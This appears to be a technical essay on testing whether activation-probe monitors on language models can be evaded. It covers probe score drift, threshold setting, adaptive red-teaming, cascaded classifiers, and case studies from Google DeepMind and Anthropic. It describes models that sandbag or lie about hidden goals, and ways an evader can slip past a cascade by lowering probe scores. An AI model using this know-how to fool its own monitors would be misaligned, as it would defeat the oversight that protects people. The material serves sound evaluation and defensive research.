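An evaluator who has confirmed an evasion still doesn't know why the probe's score fell. The changed model may have written different words, or it may represent the same words differently. Either is a problem for a deployer, but only the second supports the claim that the model has learned to hide its thoughts.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) found that wording can account for much of a probe's performance. The researchers tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias, then filtered out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and the model's written reasoning. AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. They also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias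 and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 when the probes had the unfiltered text.

If a probe like this gives a low score to a model that underperforms without mentioning it, the probe may have been detecting text about sandbagging, and the model may not have hidden anything. However, the study does not establish that the text was irrelevant to the behaviour. A model may plan its behaviour in its written reasoning, so filtering out that reasoning could also remove evidence of the plan.

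*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious intent. When the researchers removed the most predictive words, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe with no useful signal would score about 0.5, so the edited prompts must still have differed in some way that led the probe to usually rank malicious prompts below benign ones.

Jayabahu's game shows how a probe can rank cases backwards while the model still represents the truth. The game calls for the true bit with an ally and the opposite bit with a rival, so a probe fitted only to ally trials could be tracking either the true bit or the answer the game calls for. On models that lied to rivals every time, such a probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. This second probe had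 about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt stated the bit outright, it may have picked up a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believed.

Other probes detect more than wording. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false, and trained larger probes on them. They then compared two fine-tuned models that both denied having the same hidden goal, although only one was lying. After the researchers removed the models' reasoning, the transcripts had the same structure, and a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

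Some unrelated difference between the two models could have helped that probe. A further test avoided this problem by comparing each model's false denials of the goal it had with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was above 0.90 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers suggest that the last model may not have believed it had the goal. Its AUROC rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of its hidden behaviour. Comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

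A probe that detects a behaviour in one model may miss it in another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar. On another, Oak, they indicated no more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it had received the password that restored its performance. To conclude that a model has learned to hide something, evaluators need evidence that the probe detected the behaviour in that model before the pressure was applied, on texts without obvious clues.

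### Score the same texts before and after

The evaluator can separate changed wording from changed internal states by having both versions of the model read the same texts. Let s(M, x) be the probe's score when model M reads text x. The old model M₀ wrote x₀ and the new model M₁ wrote x₁. The total change in score is

s(M₁, x₁) − s(M₀, x₀) = [s(M₁, x₀) − s(M₀, x₀)] + [s(M₁, x₁) − s(M₁, x₀)].

The left-hand brackets compare two models on the same text, which measures the change in internal states. The right-hand brackets compare two texts on the same model, which measures the effect of the new wording. The probe, prompt and token positions must stay the same, and a person or judge must confirm that both texts contain the behaviour.

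The old model should read the new text too. In the table, all four scores come from harmful texts and the threshold is 1.0.

| What changed | Old text, old model | Old text, new model | New text, old model | New text, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Internal states on all harmful texts | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Internal states on the new text only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

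A test on the old texts alone would miss the change in the bottom row, because the new model represents those texts as before but represents its own harmful replies differently.

Both *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* and Shire and Kim used fixed prompts to measure drift. Shire and Kim also showed that the choice of prompts matters. They simulated an attacker who controlled a model update and tried to reduce detection of three categories of harm, one at a time. For one category, the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and neither a check of AUROC nor an estimate of the false-positive rate raised an alarm. A later check with labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did raise one. The fixed set should therefore include every type of harm that the monitor is meant to catch, as well as benign texts to show whether all scores have moved together.

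The position in the text where the probe reads the activations also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) ran texts through models before and after post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) and used probes to detect information about authorship. At the positions of the text itself, probes transferred between the two versions with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, newly fitted probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. A comparison at the text positions alone would not have shown this drop.

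For deception, the labels may not carry over from one model to the other. Hollinsworth and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that contradict something in the transcript from those that depend on what the model believes. If training removes a hidden goal, a denial that used to be a lie becomes true, and a lower score is correct. Falsehoods that contradict the transcript avoid this problem, because their labels don't depend on the model.

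If the evader can only change the prompt, the evaluator has no second version of the model to compare. The evaluator can instead take a harmful reply that evaded the monitor and place it after a plain version of the request. If the monitor now gives the reply's tokens a high score, the wording of the original prompt had changed how the model represented the reply.

### The capability cost of evasion

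The loss of performance on database queries that Bailey and colleagues reported is a capability cost of evasion. To measure such a cost, an evaluator can adapt a formula from *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Let U₀ be the share of correct answers from the original model without safeguards, and U₁ the share among replies where the jailbreak got the model to answer. The cost is

(U₀ − U₁) / U₀.

For evasion, U₁ would be the accuracy on only the replies that attempt the task and get past the monitor. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the relative loss is 25%. Leaving out refusals and flagged replies keeps answer quality separate from how often evasion succeeds. But the remaining replies may come from easier tasks, so U₀ should be the original model's accuracy on the same tasks.

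A drop in performance on one task does not protect against misuse on another. A database query needs many details to be correct, whereas a threatening letter can contain several mistakes and still frighten its recipient. Even on a difficult task, a user who can check the result can try again. At 60% accuracy, three independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct answer. The drop may also shrink as models improve, as *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found for jailbreaks, so an evaluator has to measure it for each combination of model, method and task.

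### Task success, benchmarks and human labels

A direct test of task success, where one is available, is better than a judge's opinion. For example, the evaluator can run malicious code in isolation to see whether it works, or check whether the model opened a forbidden file. For advice and other free text, the judge should assess whether the reply would help with the request, not just whether it sounds willing.

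General benchmarks show whether training has damaged the model as a whole, but they can't replace a test of the monitored task. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the models that gave garbled replies still did well on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. Anyone who looked only at those benchmarks would have assumed the models could still carry out harmful requests.

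Human annotators should check a sample of the judge's labels. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on a safety method for models that take audio input, reports such a check on 500 replies. The annotators did not know which model or defence had produced each reply or how the judge had labelled it. The judge had called 226 of the replies unsafe, but the annotators considered 43 of those safe, because the judge had reacted to the topic rather than the content. Only 3 of the 274 replies it called safe were unsafe.

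These errors made the researchers' defence look weaker than it was, so their conclusions were cautious. In a test of evasion, the same errors would make the monitor look worse than it is. Annotators in such a test should not see the monitor's scores either, since a high score could influence their labels.

The sample should include many unflagged replies that the judge called harmful, because those determine the evasion rate. It should also include unflagged replies that the judge called harmless, because any evasions the judge missed would be among them. Suppose there are 9,900 of these. If annotators read a random 300 and find nothing harmful, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 9,900 are harmful, but that could still mean up to 98 missed evasions.

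## Set the false-alarm rate and judge how hard the test tried

Nobody can evade a monitor that flags everything, so an evasion rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The deployer also has to be able to handle that many false alarms.

### How many false alarms can a deployer afford?

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, nearly all of them benign. A false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100,000 false alarms a day, and a rate of 0.05% produces about 5,000. If 1,000 of the exchanges are harmful and the monitor catches 60% of them at the 1% rate, only about one alarm in 168 is real. A deployer with only enough reviewers for 5,000 false alarms would have to raise the threshold, and the 60% catch rate would no longer apply. A deployer who passes flagged exchanges to a second, slower classifier can tolerate more false alarms.

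Small errors in the rate also matter. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on language models as classifiers, gives the example of an email filter that sends analysts 500 legitimate messages a day at a false-positive rate of 1%. At 1.5%, it would send them 750.

Recall can fall steeply when fewer false alarms are allowed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested four kinds of detector that use a model's internals, on four chat models and twelve families of published jailbreaks. On Llama-2, a linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.95. It caught 70.5% of the jailbreak prompts when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms, but only 36.3% when it was set for 1%. No internal detector averaged more than 41.6% at the 1% setting. These figures count attack prompts whether or not the model's reply was harmful, so not every miss is an evasion.

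Recall at one false-positive rate also poorly predicts recall at another. For one detector and one family of jailbreaks, recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An evaluator who needs to know recall at a 0.05% false-positive rate therefore has to measure it at that rate.

### Setting and resetting the threshold

The evaluator should set the threshold on benign texts not used to fit the probe, then measure the false-positive rate on a separate set of benign texts. If the evaluator uses the same texts for both, the measured rate matches the target by construction. The evaluator should also fix the threshold before seeing the results on the test's bad cases. Developers may consider misses as well as false alarms when choosing the threshold. Kramár and colleagues did this on a validation set, giving false alarms the most weight.

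The benign texts also have to resemble the traffic the monitor will screen. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for 5% false alarms on curated instructions, the linear probe flagged between 12% and 20% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real prompts instead lowered the probe's average recall on the model Vicuna from 76.5% to 40.3%.

The share of prompts a monitor flags can differ even between two collections of real prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1% of one collection, and the same monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

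After a model update, an evaluator may reset the threshold if the deployer would do the same. Shire and Kim measured the effect of resetting it after the update that had raised false alarms from 1.01% to 15.12%.

| Monitor | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0% | 39.6% |
| After the update, old threshold | 15.1% | 79.1% |
| After the update, threshold reset | About 1% | 35.1% |

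At the original false-positive rate, the monitor had become slightly worse at catching harmful prompts, although with the old threshold it seemed twice as good. After another update, recall at the old threshold fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The threshold probably explains most of that loss, because AUROC fell by only 0.004 and false alarms nearly disappeared, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for evasion.

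In all nine of Shire and Kim's measurements, resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts brought the false-positive rate to within a relative 2% of its target. The method requires prompts from the same population as the original ones, stored where no attacker can alter them. An evaluator should reset the threshold using the deployer's own procedure, without looking at the bad cases, and report recall at the old and new thresholds.

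### What counts as one case?

An evaluator can count false alarms and misses per token, reply, conversation or agent episode (an agent's whole run at a task). If each of n opportunities in a benign conversation has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the opportunities are independent, the conversation has a probability of

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of raising at least one. A rate of 0.05% per reply becomes about 1% for a conversation of 20 replies. Gao notes that without independence, the probability can lie anywhere between p and np (or 1, if np is larger). In this example the range is 0.05% to 1%, so the rate per conversation has to be measured directly.

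In an audit of four monitors, Gao fixed the unit of counting in advance. The monitors had to recognise high-stakes inputs and predict whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would carry out instructions planted in a tool's output, and whether a web agent would fail a task. Gao compared a detector that used visible information such as the text, an activation probe, and a combination of the two. Gao used separate benign cases to set thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the true false-alarm rate within limits of 5% and 10%. The table shows the combined monitors' results on the test cases.

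| Monitor's task | Counted as one case | Benign cases for the threshold | 5% budget: false alarms, recall | 10% budget: false alarms, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | One input | 69 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusals | One request | 372 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| Planted instructions | Ten attempts at one task | 100 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| Web tasks | One task template | 23 | No threshold | No threshold |

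There were too few benign cases to set a threshold for the web monitor. If the designer puts the threshold at the highest of m independent benign scores, the probability that more than 5% of all benign cases score above it is 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% only when m is at least 59. The monitor for high-stakes inputs had 69 cases, just enough to set a threshold, but the threshold was so high that fewer than 1% of benign test inputs exceeded it. Its recall of 64.2% is therefore a better result than the same recall would be at a 5% false-alarm rate, and more benign cases might have justified a lower threshold.

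The monitor for planted instructions had enough benign cases but raised twice as many false alarms as the 10% budget allowed. The activation probe alone raised false alarms in 14 of 75 safe cases. Gao calculates that this many would occur only 0.17% of the time if the test cases came from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold.

Recall also depended on whether a case was one attempt or ten. In this task, a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case, so allowing more attempts raised the threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector without activations caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases (35.7%) when a case was a single attempt, but 2 of 38 (5.3%) when it was ten. Gao made this comparison after the main test and the samples are small, but a deployer whose agent tries each task once can't rely on the ten-attempt figure.

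Gao found that, with the 5% budget, adding activations raised recall by 26 points for high-stakes inputs and 11 points for refusals, and doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail.

Misses are often better counted by attack strategy than by prompt. The linear probe that caught an average of 70.5% of jailbreak prompts on Llama-2 caught only 0.2% of the 500 prompts in one family. All 500 asked for essentially the same thing, so Tehabsim and colleagues applied the same construction to 850 different requests. They tested these on another detector, which had also missed nearly the whole family on Llama-3, and it caught 0.7% of them. The misses depended on the construction rather than the request, so it would be misleading to count them as hundreds of separate discoveries. An evaluator should report recall for each strategy as well as the average, because the average depends on how many prompts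 of each kind the test includes.

### Fifty tries at a monitor that catches 95%

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent. It catches all 50 of a user's attempts with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so a user who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. If the first flag ends the user's access, they can only succeed if the monitor misses their first attempt, so one account has a 5% chance. Someone who can open 50 accounts again has a 92% chance of at least one success.

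Ending access at the first flag makes false alarms more harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1% per exchange, an innocent user with 100 exchanges would have a 63% chance of losing access, assuming false alarms are independent. At 0.05%, the chance would be about 5%.

Independence is a strong assumption, since misses tend to cluster by strategy. In each row of the next table, the monitor misses 5% of tries on average, and each user stays with one strategy for all 50 tries.

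| Pattern of misses | Chance of at least one miss in 50 tries | Chance that the next try works after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every try has a 5% chance | 92% | 5% |
| Half the strategies work 10% of the time, the others never | 50% | 10% |
| 5% of strategies always work, the others never | 5% | 100% |

When misses are correlated, fewer users succeed, but those who do can succeed repeatedly. The average number of misses per user is 2.5 in every row. Ending access at the first flag reduces that average to about 0.05 when tries are independent. When 5% of strategies always work, the average stays at 2.5 because the users who succeed never trigger a flag. They can also share a working strategy with others. A user who switches strategy after every failure gets close to the 92% chance of succeeding again.

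Users who learn which attempts raised a flag may also improve with each try, and the 92% is then no longer an upper limit.

### No evasions in 60 tries

If a test finds no evasions in n independent tries, the highest evasion rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. For 60 tries it is 4.9%, so a clean record in 60 tries barely rules out the monitor that misses 5% and lets through at least one of 50 attempts 92% of the time.

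The same bound applies to a monitor's alarms. A monitor that detects none of 60 harmful cases may still have a recall of nearly 5%, and one that raises no false alarms on 60 benign texts may have a false-positive rate just as high. The table shows how many independent cases, all without an event, are needed to rule out rates above a given level.

| Highest rate still compatible with the result | Cases needed |
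|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

A deployer who needs a false-positive rate of 0.05% must therefore test at least 5,990 benign texts, and more if any of them raises an alarm. These numbers are valid only for a random sample from the population of interest. Sixty rewordings of one jailbreak provide little evidence about other strategies, and no sample of existing attacks puts an upper bound on how well a new one could work.

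### When is a failed attack evidence of robustness?

A failed attack is strong evidence that a monitor is robust only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak one. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking a monitor is equally likely to be robust or weak, and that no attack works on a robust one. A failed attack raises the probability that the monitor is robust from 50% to 59% if the attack would defeat a weak monitor 30% of the time, and to 95% if it would do so 95% of the time.

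An attack designed for other systems may well belong to the first kind. Carlini and colleagues, whose 2019 guidelines for image classifiers set the standard for such tests, consider evaluation with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. The evaluator has to ask why existing attacks might fail against this particular monitor and design new ones that address those reasons.

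*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this for 13 defences. The researchers looked for possible weaknesses in each paper and its source code, built an attack around them, and revised it using what they learned from each attempt. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) notes that researchers still overstated the robustness of defences published after the 2019 guidelines, and that this can happen even when they follow the guidelines. Language model defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to overcome 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

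Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, rather than how much effort it took to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A deployer who worries mainly about casual users also needs to know how much effort evasion takes, since a monitor that takes a day to evade may stop most of them. The test should therefore allow more effort than attackers are expected to make, and record what each level of effort achieved.

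Several of Carlini and colleagues' checks can reveal whether a search was too weak. The checks deal with altered images, so some need adapting to activation monitors.

| Check | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The search defeats a monitor that the evaluator has deliberately weakened. | The search doesn't work, so its failure elsewhere means nothing. |
| Doubling the effort doesn't increase the number of evasions. | The search stopped too early. |
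| A larger budget never leads to fewer evasions. | The search contains an error. |
| The search can always lower the score if the behaviour doesn't have to survive. | The search has trouble with the score itself, because ordinary harmless text would pass. |
| The methods differ substantially from one another. | Several failures may amount to only one. |

The fourth check replaces the rule that an attack should always succeed if it can alter an image without limit. That rule doesn't apply when the attack has to preserve the monitored behaviour, because a good monitor might catch every harmful reply.

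Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks case by case, so that an input counts as a success if any attack works on it. If two methods each evade the monitor on a different 30 of 100 prompts, an attacker who can try both succeeds on 60. Reporting 30%, the rate for either method alone, would give half the attacker's actual success rate.

They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. For activation monitors, the most important question is whether the attack targeted the whole system, including the rule for combining token scores, the threshold and the response to a flag.

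### What to report

The evaluator should report the evader's budget and feedback, the number of tries per case, and the methods and settings used, including those that failed.

Results should show how evasion changes as the budget grows. Suppose two monitors give these results at the same false-positive rate:

| Tries per case | Cases evaded, monitor A | Cases evaded, monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
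| 10 | 3% | 8% |
| 100 | 3% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 51% |

A test with one try per case would rate the monitors equally. Monitor B's rate is still rising at 1,000 tries, so 51% is a lower bound on what a larger budget could achieve. Monitor A's flat results are encouraging if the search passed the checks above, but they could mean the search kept repeating the same few ideas.

The stopping rule also affects the estimate. If testers stop at their first evasion and divide one by the number of tries, their estimate will average about 16% when the true rate is 5% per try, because lucky early successes produce very high estimates. If they stop when they run out of time or patience, they may miss evasions that a slightly longer search would have found. The evaluator should therefore choose a stopping rule in advance, such as a fixed number of tries or continuing until doubling the effort finds nothing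 new, and report any departure from it.

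## Compare the test with the deployment it is meant to inform

Activation monitors run mainly in four settings, and each needs a different test.

| Setting | Evader | Access | Who can refit the monitor | Pressure on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with outside users | People, some with automated tools | Prompts, replies and often the fact that a request triggered a block | The provider, using attacks it has caught | Repeated deliberate attempts |
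| A company's own agents | The model | Its words and tool calls, plus anything about the monitor that it can read | The company, after each update | Earlier training, or a motive the model already has |
| Audit during training | The training process, or a model that recognises a test | Changes to the weights between checks | The auditor, at every checkpoint | Rewards, penalties and the choice of checkpoints |
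| Released weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Everything | Whoever runs a copy | None, since the user can remove the monitor |

A company may need several of these tests for one model. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 covers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions. It excludes cases where people's harmful intentions play a central role, so evidence about how well a monitor stops malicious customers would contribute little to it.

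For a company's own agents, the evaluator also has to test what happens after an alarm. Gao cites a critic that had an AUROC of 0.94 but could lower success rates when its verdicts triggered interventions. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes outperformed every text monitor that was given only an agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. But they warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

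An auditor who checks a model a few times before release can spend hours on each alarm and so can tolerate more false ones. It is harder to know what a score means. Hollinsworth and colleagues think ambitious audits with probes will have to wait until we better understand the personas a model can adopt, and they point out that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs.

The server running a deployed monitor also processes requests in batches of varying size, often at a different numerical precision from the one used to train the monitor. Both differences slightly change the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes to measure the effect and found it harmless when the probe reads a fixed prompt. An evaluator can therefore worry less about these differences than about the length and content of the traffic.

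### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The study by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind belongs to the first setting. Their monitor checks prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. It doesn't check the model's replies, so the results provide little evidence about a model that misbehaves on its own initiative. Harmful cyberattack requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate security work.

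To set the threshold, the researchers minimised a weighted average of error rates. A missed attack had a weight of 5, a false alarm on a benign security question a weight of 2, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50. The validation data contained only ordinary traffic and plain attack requests, so the threshold minimised

(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55.

Lowering the threshold was worthwhile only if each 0.1-point rise in false alarms cut misses by more than 1 point. Jailbreaks and reworded requests did not affect this choice.

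The weights strongly affect how easy the monitor appears to evade. When the researchers first gave misses a weight of 1, the same probe design raised false alarms on 0.21% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 69.61% of the reworded requests instead of 42.46%.

The next table compares the selected probe with three language models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as classifiers, and with a probe of the same architecture that combines token scores differently.

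| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, benign security prompts | Missed, long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, "adaptive red teaming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Same architecture, other rule | 0.5% | 12.75% | 1.73% | 3.58% | 22.97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 33.87% |
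| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 41.76% |

In the last test set, the language model rewrote each request only once, without seeing how the monitor responded, although the set's name suggests an attacker who adjusts to the monitor. The only optimisation came beforehand, when an automated search improved the model's instructions and raised its success rate from 20% to 26%.

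The researchers had started with a more adaptive attacker, which learned after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful reply. Over several rounds, it did worse than the same number of independent first attempts. The feedback may have been of little use, or the attacking model may have used it badly. A person might learn more from the same feedback, so the result doesn't show that hiding the monitor's verdicts is unnecessary.

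The language models also struggled with this set. Of its 431 requests, the selected probe missed 183, Flash Lite 180, Pro 146 and Flash 89. The difference between the probe and Flash is too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals for the miss rate are about 38% to 47% for the probe and 17% to 25% for Flash. But Flash also raised false alarms on twice as many benign security questions, and a probe using the other rule for combining token scores came close to Flash's miss rate. The selected probe's high miss rate therefore reflects its configuration and can't be taken as the limit of what probes can do.

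For a deployer concerned about a customer with modest means, 42.46% is a better guide than the 2.41% for known jailbreaks. The check on behaviour was fairly strict, because an automated rater counted a success only if the reply was at least as harmful as the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. But nobody in this test spent days studying the monitor, so a determined attacker could do better. The researchers say that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks".

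Some of the largest errors in the study came from long prompts rather than evasion. A standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 9.98% of harmful requests in short prompts and 87.88% in very long ones. Its training data contained no long prompts, and adding them solved most of the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. If customers can submit whole code repositories, a test that uses only short prompts doesn't represent the deployment, even if the test's attacker is skilled.

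### Cascades

A probe can be the first stage of a cascade, in which a cheap classifier handles the clear cases and sends the doubtful ones to a more expensive classifier. The version for Gemini uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. It allows requests with a probe score of τ₁ or less, treats those with a score of τ₂ or more as attacks, and leaves the decision on the rest to a larger language model. By using Gemini 2.5 Flash on fewer than 10% of requests, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

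An evader can defeat such a cascade with a request that scores below τ₁, which never reaches the language model, or with one that scores between the thresholds and fools the language model. Suppose the probe places 30 of 100 harmful requests below τ₁, 50 between the thresholds and 20 above τ₂, and the language model catches 40 of the middle 50. The cascade then catches 60. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 70, because the 30 requests below τ₁ never reach it.

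Evaluators should measure the share of harmful requests that score below τ₁, the first-stage threshold. The miss rate at the threshold the probe would use alone doesn't measure this, because the provider can set τ₁ much lower. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but doesn't block anyone.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system of this kind at Anthropic. It protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from the model throughout every exchange, including while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from a smaller Claude model. The final score is

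0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Because the probe score also counts toward the final score, an evader can gain by lowering it even if the exchange still reaches the second stage. Suppose the system blocks final scores above 1.0. With a probe score of 1 and a second-stage classifier score of 2, the final score is 1.45 and the system blocks the exchange. If the evader lowers the probe score to −0.5, the final score falls to about 0.63 and the system allows the exchange, even though the classifier score is still 2.

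On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, combining the scores of the probe and the small classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone. Their predictions were also less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. However, the researchers chose the weights using the same data on which they reported the result. The recorded attackers had also been working against other systems, so the data can't show how the combination copes with someone who is attacking both parts.

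Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored traffic alongside the system already in use. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, the second stage would check about 550,000. Nearly all traffic is benign, so 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

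#### What the red-teamers found

Participants in a bounty programme had access to the protected model and tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. The maximum payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and sent it about 198,000 queries.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack answered more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability in the final system. The headline result is that no universal jailbreak succeeded, but this required a single attack to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target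 questions. An attack that answers at least six of the eight seems to meet that definition, so the count of high-risk vulnerabilities matters as well as the headline result.

The paper compares the final system with three earlier ones, none of which used a probe. The first had separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second had a single "exchange classifier" that judged each reply in the context of its prompt, and the third put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The last column of the table gives 95% Poisson intervals calculated from the published counts.

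| System | Share of traffic refused | Vulnerabilities / queries | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage, no probe | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

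If events are rare and independent, the Poisson distribution can be used to calculate a 95% interval for their expected number. For a test that produces 2 events in 0.226 million queries, the interval is 0.24 to 7.22 events, or 1.1 to 32.0 per million queries. For 13 events, the interval is 6.92 to 22.23, or 10.0 to 32.0 per million.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the separate classifiers, but the two intervals overlap almost completely. Intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both systems had the same underlying rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's share of the queries, and two or fewer would have turned up there about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the final system and the separate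 classifiers gives about 15%. The improvement may well be real, but these counts are too small to establish it.

The intervals are probably too narrow as well, because one tester's idea can lead to several related discoveries. The campaigns also differed in ways other than the defence. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave the testers sample questions with marking criteria, and paid more for attacks that answered many questions. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the low rates more impressive. However, the final system refused somewhat more traffic than the two systems before it, which should also have helped it catch more attacks.

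Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probes, using automated tools and substantial effort. Participants in the programme had made 569,000 queries without finding an attack that answered all eight questions. This is good evidence that a large number of queries can't replace skilled attackers. The paper reports no comparable expert success against the final system, which may be because the system is stronger or because experts haven't tried as hard.

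#### The cost to the attacker

Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much two attacks that could get past the separate classifiers reduced the model's capability. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. Guessing would yield 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's ability to answer these questions.

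The difference between the two attacks is a reason not to rely on this loss of ability. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. They also measured the loss on an earlier system, and an attack that gets past the final system might cause a larger or smaller loss.

### Activation monitors in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes a cascade that guards against harmful cyber use. A probe screens the activations of all traffic and passes anything it flags to a trained language-model classifier, which uses the probe's verdict in deciding whether to block. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its own automated red-teamers to the training data and gave extra weight to long agentic tasks. A test on a probe without this training would therefore underestimate how hard the deployed safeguard is to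 evade.

The card also shows that the definition of a miss can change from one model to another. Anthropic uses the same classifier for Opus 5 as for Claude Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may help users find vulnerabilities in source code. A reply that counted as an evasion on Fable 5 could be permitted on Opus 5, so an evaluator who reuses the old labels would overstate the evasion rate. Approved security professionals can also apply to have some blocks removed. Someone who abuses such an exemption doesn't have to evade the monitor, so an evasion test wouldn't reveal the abuse.

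Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Probes also monitor this model for cyber misuse, according to *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the card's cybersecurity chapter. Restricting access changes the threat model, because partners have more to lose than anonymous customers and can't easily open new accounts.

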